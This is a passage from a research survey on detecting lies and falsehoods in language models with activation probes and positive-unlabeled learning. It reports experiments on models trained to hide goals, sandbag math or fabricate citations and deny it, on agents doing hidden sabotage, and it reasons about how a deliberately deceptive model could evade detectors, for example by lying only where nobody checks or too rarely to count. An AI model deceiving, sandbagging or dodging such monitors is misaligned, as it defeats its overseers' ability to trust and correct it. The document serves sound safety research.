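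Learning is only mildly harder if the verified truths are a biased selection of the kinds of truth found in the pool. The learner can use the same rule as before, accepting all the verified truths and as few pool statements as possible. It needs roughly 1/r times as many verified truths, or four times as many in the example, and no more unlabeled statements than before. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better.

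The cost can be enormous if the verified truths also include kinds that never occur in the pool. Let each statement be a list of k numbers between 0 and 1, and let λ limit how abruptly labels can change, so that truths and falsehoods are always at least 1/λ apart. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that a learner can fail unless the total number of verified and unlabeled statements is at least

√(2(1 + λ)ᵏ(1 − 2(2ε + δ))/3) − 2

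where ε is the error rate the team will accept and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it. With λ = 1 and both tolerances at 5%, the minimum is about 700 statements for 20 dimensions and 770 trillion for 100. This holds even when r is 0.5, at least half the statements are true, and the learner chooses from a very simple class of classifiers.

Mansouri and Ben-David's algorithm for this case divides the space into small boxes, discards each verified truth whose box contains no pool statement, and applies the usual rule to the rest. A verified truth is therefore useful only if some pool statement is nearby, and in many dimensions nearly all the boxes are empty. Under the same separation, 20 dimensions require about 10¹⁹ boxes. In the guarantee, only the required number of unlabeled statements grows exponentially with dimension. They note that unlabeled statements are often plentiful, but no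 team has that many.

The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that every method fails on some arrangement of truths and falsehoods, but not that language models arrange them that way. A probe can work on a topic it wasn't trained on if truth lies along the same direction there. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. Probes trained with labels on any one kind worked well on the other four.

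Mansouri and Ben-David also give a bound for arbitrary mismatches, but it is useful only for small ones. If the team knows α, the bound adds a penalty of up to 8α times the largest gap between a region's share of the verified truths and its share of the pool's truths. These regions are where two classifiers in the class disagree. With α = 0.9, every gap must be below 0.7 percentage points to keep this penalty below 5 points.

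#### Using data from the new setting

Kumagai and colleagues reweight the old data to resemble the new. In the example above, the weight would be 0.5/0.125 = 4 for a verified truth on a hard subject and 0.5/0.875 = 0.57 for one on an easy subject. The team doesn't need to know what kind of change has occurred, but for PU data the method needs a few verified truths and unlabeled statements from the new setting, as well as the class priors. Like propensity weights, these weights can't help with a topic missing from the old data.

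Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, need no new labeled examples. They allow the labeled class to change completely, but assume that the other class has the same distribution in both settings. For a truth detector, this means that truths may change but falsehoods may not. The team needs verified truths that are representative of the old pool, an old and a new pool, and the share of truths in each. It can then solve the old mixture equation for P_F, as before, and use the result to find the new truths:

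P_T′ = [P_U′ − (1 − α′)P_F]/α′

The earlier probe flagged 10% of truths and 90% of falsehoods. If, for instance, it still flags 90% of falsehoods and flags 40% of a new pool with α′ = 0.7, it must be flagging (0.40 − 0.27)/0.7, or about 19%, of the new truths. Without verifying any new statement, the team has learned that its false-alarm rate has nearly doubled.

One of their methods first weights each statement in the old pool by its estimated probability of being false, which turns the pool into a substitute set of falsehoods, and then trains a classifier on that set and the new pool. Another combines both steps in a single training objective, so that errors from the first don't carry over to the second.

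The assumption is hard to defend for truths and falsehoods, because new topics bring new errors. It suits caught lies better, because a model's lies might change while its honest statements stay much the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the similar example of spam, where senders keep changing their tactics while ordinary email changes slowly.

If only the falsehoods change, the problem is easy because the old verified truths are still representative. The team can collect a new unlabeled pool and run ordinary PU learning with those truths as the positive examples. A classifier trained on labeled examples of the old falsehoods lacks this advantage because those examples may not represent the new ones. If both classes change arbitrarily, Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning is impossible without more data or assumptions.

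A team that ignores the mismatch may end up detecting it instead of falsehoods. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) deliberately detect this kind of mismatch in images. They treat ordinary photographs as the labeled class and train a PU detector to pick out corrupted, stylized or computer-generated images from an unlabeled mixture. The detector matches fully supervised methods. If a team's verified truths came from an encyclopedia and its pool from chat logs, a PU detector could separate the two sources equally well by flagging everything that sounds like chat.

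### The feature stops tracking truth

Suppose that in all of a team's data, a model's true answers are also the ones that follow its instructions. A probe trained on this data may detect obedience instead of truth, and the team couldn't tell from the data. If someone later instructs the model to give wrong answers, such a probe will classify them as true. Weighting the old statements by topic or style can't fix this, because obedience and truth coincide in every one of them. The team needs new examples in which false answers follow the instructions or true answers violate them.

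Even new examples won't help if truth has become hard for any probe to read from the activations. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe, with labels, on the changed statements. If the new probe works, the information is still there and the old probe was using the wrong direction.

#### Altered text and harder tasks

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran this check on ten language models. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained probes with labels on the altered statements themselves. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. The AUROC fell steadily as the text became less probable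 under the model.

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost accuracy fastest. Separability fell about as quickly on questions that the 8-billion-parameter model could answer correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline. Translation did more damage than its effect on the text's likelihood would predict. Some of the changes are artificial, and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to scatter punctuation through sentences. The translation result is more worrying for a team whose model serves people in several languages.

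Negation had no effect on the retrained nonlinear probes. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. This result suggests that the probes caused those failures, not the activations.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this failure depends on the layer. They trained linear probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using labeled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth of the model's 32 layers onward, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of that kind. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked a false statement as truer than a true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. A team that tested only affirmative statements would have no reason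 to prefer the middle layers.

Probes also did worse on harder tasks at later layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. Truth was less separable in calculations with two or three operations, and probes didn't transfer well between them. Statements get longer as these tasks get harder, so Poulis and colleagues can't rule out an effect of length.

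Even the prompt can change the direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it. The question also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic generalized weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. A team should therefore fit and use its probe with the same prompt.

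#### Flattery and conversation

Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among the five kinds of statement, but not to sycophantic lies, in which a model adopts a user's wrong answer. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science and math questions, then asked again after a fictional user had claimed relevant expertise and given an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these cases.

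The probes did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. But Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in that test, because the user was expecting false ones. A falsehood detector shouldn't flag true statements, so a poor score on that test isn't necessarily a fault.

A single probe trained with labels from all the datasets did well on every one, so a shared direction exists, even though probes trained on narrower data don't find it. Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make this direction harder to find. For the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before chat training and 0.62 after it.

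Ying and colleagues can predict almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer, using a similarity measure that explains 98% of the variation in AUROC. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and new data with covariance Σ, it is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Since the second probe already works there, it isn't surprising that a probe with similar scores works too. The measure also doesn't help a team that has no labels in the new setting, because training the second probe requires them.

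A truth direction can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model using yes-or-no questions with known answers. They included examples where a user declares an "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers, so that the probes couldn't rely on what the model was expected to say. They then gave the model conversations in which an AI discussed its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, the probes scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while their scores for general science questions barely changed.

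Checking a detector on general knowledge would therefore miss the problem. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect, but a science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one.

#### Role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Their dataset has 8,916 answers from three models to questions that the models answer correctly as ordinary assistants. They count a character's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default. Whether it is a lie in the stricter sense is open to dispute, since the model may represent the claim differently while playing the role.

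In the simpler test, each true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer follows a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. The harder test puts both answers after the same character prompt. A third test reverses the usual link between telling the truth and following instructions. For example, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

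| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
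| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the older probes score well in the left-hand column, but nearly all of them fail when truth and obedience conflict. The new probe's training data include questions that the model is told to answer wrongly, so obedience no longer predicts truth. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because they weren't in its training data.

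Removing known confounders may not be enough. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for obedience, likely wording, and a character's private beliefs, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

### What these failures mean for label-free detectors

Almost all the probes in these experiments were trained on labeled data. Haller and colleagues found that truth became less separable even for probes retrained with labels. When this happens, a label-free probe on the same activations will also perform worse.

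Where the direction has moved, a label-free probe has the advantage that a team can refit it on the new statements without labeling them. But refitting finds truth only if the method's assumptions still hold. In role-play, the character's beliefs may be more prominent than truth, so refitting could find those beliefs instead, and the team would have no labels to reveal the mistake.

Failures caused by obedience don't apply as directly to label-free methods. Training with labels rewards any feature that matches them, while methods such as CCS and HaloScope favor features that vary a lot. A label-free probe could therefore avoid tracking obedience if truth varied more than obedience did. The last three older probes in the table come closest to testing this, because they learned without truth labels, from contrasting instructions or a single pair of answers. None did well on all three tests,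 but two used so little data that their results are weak evidence about label-free methods in general.

The "Are you being deceptive?" probe also shows that the correct choice of "true" side can change with the setup. Its developers had reversed the obvious direction because that worked better in their own experiments. On the role-play answers, the reversed direction was correct only when the prompts were the same.

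PU detectors are more likely to mistake obedience for truthfulness. Verified truths usually come from settings where the model was supposed to be truthful, so a detector that learned to recognize obedient answers would classify nearly all of them as true. It would also classify falsehoods as true when the model had been instructed to state them.

### Broad training data

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from FIBS, the dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues. It contains 163,016 labeled transcripts in 28 groups, covering many kinds of conversation and deception. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing example, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with "yes" or "no" as the reply. Honest and deceptive answers each appear with both replies, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing "yes" or "no".

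Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid much of the labeling problem by using mostly falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript. If a search tool reports that a file is missing and the assistant says it found the file, anyone can label the statement without knowing what the model believes about the wider world. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

They then tested the probes on AI agents doing long computer tasks, some of which were also instructed to carry out a hidden harmful task. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", or a more specific version, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". On two sabotage benchmarks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions. Those monitors also cost far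 more to run. The differences were larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

This differed greatly from the training data, which were mostly short, artificial conversations written by other models. Performance on one benchmark kept improving as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 examples, but performance was much worse on the smallest models. Together with the joint training of Ying and colleagues, these results suggest that many failures to generalize come from narrow training data, although the probes here were also more flexible than the usual linear ones.

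The probes also detected some lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and compared these denials with honest denials of goals the models didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, a model trained to do badly at math on purpose. They give evidence that this model may not represent itself as having the goal unless the conversation contains an example of the behavior, and including one raised the AUROC to 0.93. But a simpler method, comparing how likely the models were to say they had or hadn't been truthful, worked about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

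One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to free users. When business customers asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may take on a different character with free users, one that "believes" it has no such goal.

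FIBS doesn't show that label-free detectors would generalize as well, because every training example had a label. But it weakens one argument for them, that labels are hard to get, because labeling is easy when the transcript shows what is false. A useful comparison would be to hide the labels of the falsehoods in FIBS, train a PU detector on the rest, and run the same tests.

Even a detector that still works in a new setting needs the correction for a new share of falsehoods. In one comparison of identical denials by two models, a FIBS probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, using a threshold set on data like its training data. At those rates, 78% of its flags would be correct if 10% of the denials were lies, but only 24% would be correct if 1% were lies.

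## When the model deceives on purpose

PU theory assumes that the source of the data doesn't change in response to the detector, just as a disease doesn't change its symptoms when a hospital buys a new test. This assumption might fail for a model that deceives on purpose, because what it lies about, in which contexts and how often could all depend on what it expects people to check. The theorems still hold, but the model can influence whether their assumptions are met.

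The PU papers discussed so far don't cover deliberate deception, so the arguments in the next three subsections are inferences from their theorems. The labeled class now consists of verified honest statements. The class prior α is the share of honest statements in the pool, and P_F is the distribution of lies.

### Lies that resemble honest statements

If a model's lies have the same activations as its honest statements, irreducibility fails completely, and the team estimates that there are no lies, however many there are. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that training a model against a detector can teach the model to evade it. A detector that works today may therefore not work after further training.

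When lies resemble only one kind of honest statement, a team can work out how many lies there are without being able to identify them. Suppose a pool of 10,000 statements contains 200 lies, all of them denials such as "I don't have that information", with the same activations as honest denials. Denials make up 5% of honest statements, so the pool has 490 honest denials and 9,310 other honest statements. The team sees that 95% of its verified honest statements aren't denials, divides 9,310 by 0.95, and correctly concludes that 9,800 statements are honest. But it can't tell which of the 690 denials are lies, since each has the same 29% chance of being one.

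Irreducibility holds in this example, so the lies can be counted, but that doesn't make a good detector possible. The count is also fragile. If denials made up 7% of a completely honest pool but only 5% of the verified statements, the same calculation would give about 210 lies when there were none.

### Lies where nobody checks

A model could be honest wherever people are likely to check its answers and lie elsewhere. Any honest statements it makes elsewhere then have a propensity of zero, because nobody verifies them.

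Suppose a pool of 10,000 statements contains 9,000 from settings where people check, all of them honest, and 1,000 from settings where nobody checks. If the activations reveal the setting, the verified statements match only the first 9,000, so the estimated share of lies is 10% whether the unchecked statements contain no lies or 1,000. A detector trained on these data could learn to recognize the unchecked settings instead of lies. The lower bound on the share of lies also fails, because it requires the detector to flag the pool's honest statements no more often than the verified ones.

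The team could start checking answers in those settings, but the results would be representative only if the model didn't notice the checks. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether system prompts from the MASK benchmark looked like ones they would meet in deployment. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the prompt author's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher". The question itself may have made the models suspicious, and a model that recognizes a test when asked may not behave differently during one. Still, the team can't assume that the model won't notice its checks.

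### Lies too rare to count

A model can lie so rarely that no count of flagged statements would reveal the lies. Suppose a detector flags a region of activation space that contains 1% of honest statements and half of all lies, and the team knows the 1% figure exactly. In a pool of 10,000 honest statements, about 100 would fall in the region, with a standard deviation of about 10. The team would need to see about 120 there before it had much reason to suspect lies.

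If a share f of the pool consists of lies, the expected number in the region is

10,000 × [0.01(1 − f) + 0.5f] = 100 + 4,900f

This reaches 120 when f is about 0.4%. A pool with 0.3% lies contains 30 of them, and the roughly 15 that fall in the region are well within ordinary variation. At 0.4%, the count would exceed 120 only about half the time. For it to exceed 120 nine times in ten, about 0.7% of the pool would have to be lies.

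In general, if the region holds a share t of honest statements and c of lies, and the pool has n statements, the smallest share that stands out by two standard deviations is about

2√(t(1 − t)/n) / (c − t)

| Statements in the pool | Smallest share of lies that stands out | Number of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41% | 41 |
| 100,000 | 0.13% | 128 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 406 |

With a larger pool, the team can detect a smaller share of lies, but the number of lies that can go unnoticed grows. In practice the team also has to estimate t. With 1,000 verified honest statements, the uncertainty in t alone raises the smallest detectable share to about 1.3%, and enlarging the pool barely lowers it.

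A purer region would help much more. If it held only 0.01% of honest statements but still held half the lies, a pool of 10,000 statements with 10 lies would have about six statements in the region, compared with the one the team would expect if there were no lies. But to show that the region is this pure, the team would need to test about 30,000 verified honest statements and find none in it.

These limits apply to counting lies, but the team can also read the flagged statements. If 0.1% of the statements in the pool are lies, about 5 of the 105 flagged statements will be too. The team will find them only if it can recognize a lie, which is hard when a model is lying about its own goals or knowledge.

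### True, or the answer called for

The role-play tests showed that a probe can detect obedience instead of truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show exactly when the training data are not enough to distinguish the two.

In each round, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to values changes every round, so a probe can't succeed by learning that one letter means "true".

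| User | Value of the flag | Answer called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical in ally rounds, so a probe trained on those rounds to predict the flag gets the same labels as one trained to predict the answer called for. Training therefore produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally rounds would not help, because the columns agree in every one.

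With rivals, the flag and the required answer have opposite labels, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. An AUROC far below 0.5 for the flag could therefore come from a probe that follows the required answer, even if the model still represents the flag well.

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game by rewarding it for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In three separate training runs, the model gave a false answer to every rival. At the last layer, probes trained on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the flag in rival rounds. Probes trained on labeled rounds with both kinds of user reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the flag could still be read from them.

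The failure depended on the model and the layer. At earlier layers, probes trained on ally rounds could identify the flag correctly even in rival rounds, but someone with only the ally rounds would have no reason to prefer those layers. Two other models, versions of Llama and Mistral, learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the flag. The ally-trained probes for these models scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the last layer, so aliasing does not always produce an inverted probe.

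Testing on additional honest examples doesn't solve the problem. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu instructed a Llama model to deceive rivals and compared two probes, each trained on ally rounds under a different system prompt. Under one of those prompts, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally rounds, but their AUROCs on rival rounds were 0.080 and 0.986.

#### Caveats

The system prompt states the flag, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit. One prompt, for example, said that queue P held 74 items and queue Q held 21, and that the bit was 1 if P held fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of round was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it wasn't copying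 a word from the prompt. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the main result remains untested for inferred facts.

The successful probes also trained on about twice as many examples as the ally-only probes, and Jayabahu did not compare them on training sets of equal size. The model also may not use the bit that a probe can read. Pushing the Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

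#### What carries over to PU data

Jayabahu's probes are not PU detectors, because they predict the flag before the model answers and were trained on labeled examples of both flag values, with no unlabeled pool. The argument about labels still applies. If every verified statement is both true and the answer called for, a team trying to detect truth and a team trying to detect compliance would have the same verified set and the same unlabeled pool, so any PU method would give them the same detector.

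The pool contains answers to rivals, but they aren't labeled as true or false. A detector that learned to recognize compliance would classify the model's lies to rivals as true.

The figure of 0.006 might not apply to a PU method. Such a method is trained on a pool that includes the rivals' rounds, and it might flag all of them because they look different from the verified statements. It would then catch the lies but also flag any honest answers to rivals. I know of no experiment that has tested this.

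The remedy carries over least well to deliberate deception. Jayabahu could label the rivals' rounds because the game fixes the flag. A team using PU learning would need verified honest answers to rivals, and this model never gives any. The team could write honest answers for the model, but their activations might differ from those of answers the model chose itself. The team could instead use lies it had already caught, but Jayabahu notes that there may not be any yet.

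### Models that hold the belief they deny

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models whose lies came from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. They looked at seven families of existing models built for such tests and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A model trained to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial.

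They therefore trained 13 new models, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. One hidden behavior was inventing citations in answers about AI safety. Another was deliberately doing badly on math questions in English. For each behavior, the researchers:

1. Wrote a system prompt that described the behavior and told the model to deny it.
2. Collected responses under that prompt and had another language model edit them.
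3. Trained the model to give those responses without the prompt.
4. Asked the trained model about the behavior and kept only the lies for which its written reasoning showed the belief.

They also checked some of the beliefs in unfamiliar situations. The models trained to do badly at math reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions, including problems disguised as word puzzles. This is better evidence of a belief than a denial alone, although the written reasoning may not match what the model computes internally.

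The table compares three detectors on these models and on the original Qwen models, which lied because a prompt led them to. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
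|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The thresholds were part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues set them to flag 1% of ordinary answers, much as a PU team would if it had only honest examples. If a detector also flagged 1% of honest statements, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the lies. Yet the top detector in the table had an AUROC of 0.75, so it scored a random lie above a random honest statement three times out of four.

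The researchers also tested a version in which the hidden belief about the user's gender came from an instruction in the prompt instead of from training. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this version, so its lower accuracy on the trained models is probably due to the training. The other two detectors did poorly even on the prompted version, which suggests that they struggle with this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained.

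A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies visible in that reasoning.

All three detectors in the table were trained on labeled examples of honesty and lying, so the results don't directly measure label-free or PU methods. The results also aren't a worst case, because Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of the models to evade detection, and they note that their method may produce lies that still resemble prompted ones. Across 31 models, all the detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies when the model they examined was more capable.

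### Prompted and spontaneous lies

Researchers often get examples of lying by telling a model to lie. These examples are easy to label, but they may not represent the lies a model tells without being told to.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that a linear probe detected instructed lies much better than spontaneous ones. They gave Llama models background documents that included an embarrassing fact, such as a data breach, and asked questions that called for disclosing it. Most of the deceptive answers in their test set came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, but some were spontaneous. The probe separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

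The overall score did not show this. For the larger model, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous, so a detector that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would still catch 96% overall.

Many of the spontaneous lies are subtle, misleading by omission or euphemism, so the researchers don't conclude that the detector is broken. Some of these lies reveal the embarrassing fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. In one pair, both answers admitted that explosives had passed through a checkpoint undetected, and the detector gave the two answers nearly the same score. Another language model labeled which answers were deceptive, so some of the missed lies may be labeling errors.

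Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got a more encouraging result with a different 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 for unrelated ones. The 0.918 is the best result among several choices of where in the text to train and apply the probe, and a team would need labeled spontaneous lies to identify the best choice. AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas the 9% and 2% do.

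Transfer worked better in the other direction. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. For a team that uses lies as the labeled class, a few spontaneous lies might therefore be more useful than many instructed ones. If the labeled class contains only instructed lies, spontaneous lies have a labeling propensity of zero, and the correction for selective labeling can't recover them.

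More generally, probes can fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The research group EleutherAI built detectors for a lie-detection competition in July 2026, and all five linear probes it tested ranked honest answers above lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that giving a detector access to more of a model's layers didn't always help it detect kinds of lie absent from its training data.

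### Whether anyone can label a model's beliefs

All these experiments need a label for each lie, which requires knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can establish this reliably enough to evaluate a deception detector, and argue that there may not always be a fact about what current models believe.

It is hard to tell strategic deception from a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they think, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice could be more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to see whether the behavior depends on what the other party believes, but each behavior needs a separate investigation.

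Role-play makes a model's intent unclear. When Gemini played a secret service agent who denied a security breach, it described the agent's posture and steady voice as if it were writing fiction. Under MASK, the denial would count as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. In another test, Gemma was instructed to answer with a single letter and warned that the correct letter would help the user build a weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which makes it less clear that it meant to deceive the user.

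Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose half of the "lies" in a test set are reflexes or sincere statements that the model represents no differently from honest ones. A perfect lie detector would rank the real lies above every honest statement but rank the others no better than chance, so its AUROC would be 0.75. Two of the detectors happened to get that score on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained. So much mislabeling is unlikely there because they checked what the models believed, but the same score on a less carefully checked set would be hard to interpret.

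Written reasoning gives the clearest labels, because a model that writes "I should deny this" leaves little doubt that it means to deceive. But these labels miss any lie that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. If a team labels all other statements honest, it will include those lies in the honest class, and a detector tested on those labels may recognize only deception that the model has written about. Smith and colleagues expect deception without written reasoning to become more of a concern as models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

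### Whether a liar must represent the truth

The main reason for optimism is that a model may need to represent the truth in order to lie, so a detector could look for that knowledge instead of signs of deception. Smith and colleagues accept the premise that a model must be able to knowingly state falsehoods in order to deceive, but Berger's examples show that a model can also mislead without saying anything false.

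The argument is strongest for yes-or-no questions. If the answers are balanced, a model that doesn't use the correct answer will be right about half the time, so being wrong every time takes as much information as being right every time. This applies to Jayabahu's Gemma model, which could not have misled every rival without using the flag. The argument is weaker for open questions, because a model asked for the capital of a country could name a random city and almost always be wrong without using what it knows.

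Jayabahu's successful probes show that the truth can remain readable in a model that always lies to rivals, but they don't show that a readable truth is a sign of lying. The prompt had stated the flag, so it was just as readable in the two models that gave rivals the same answer every time.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from cases where a model says "I do not know the answer" to a question about hazardous knowledge. Sometimes this reply is honest, and sometimes the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. The words are identical in both cases, so a detector can't tell them apart by wording.

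The researchers built a direction without using any lies the models had told. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 general questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers inserted the same denials of knowledge after every question, and the direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This method does supply labels, because the denials are false after the answerable questions and true after the unanswerable ones, but nobody had to identify a lie to get them.

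The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, narrowly did so in a third, and failed in the fourth. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the subject of the question may explain part of the success. The direction was also derived from examples that shared the test's question format and one of its denial sentences. Directions derived from role-played liars mostly tracked the wording of a reply, and usually did no better than random directions when the wording was the same.

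This supports the idea that a model lying about what it knows can leave a trace of that knowledge. The trace isn't yet strong enough to reliably detect lies with few false positives. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers. Across all their test sets, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.
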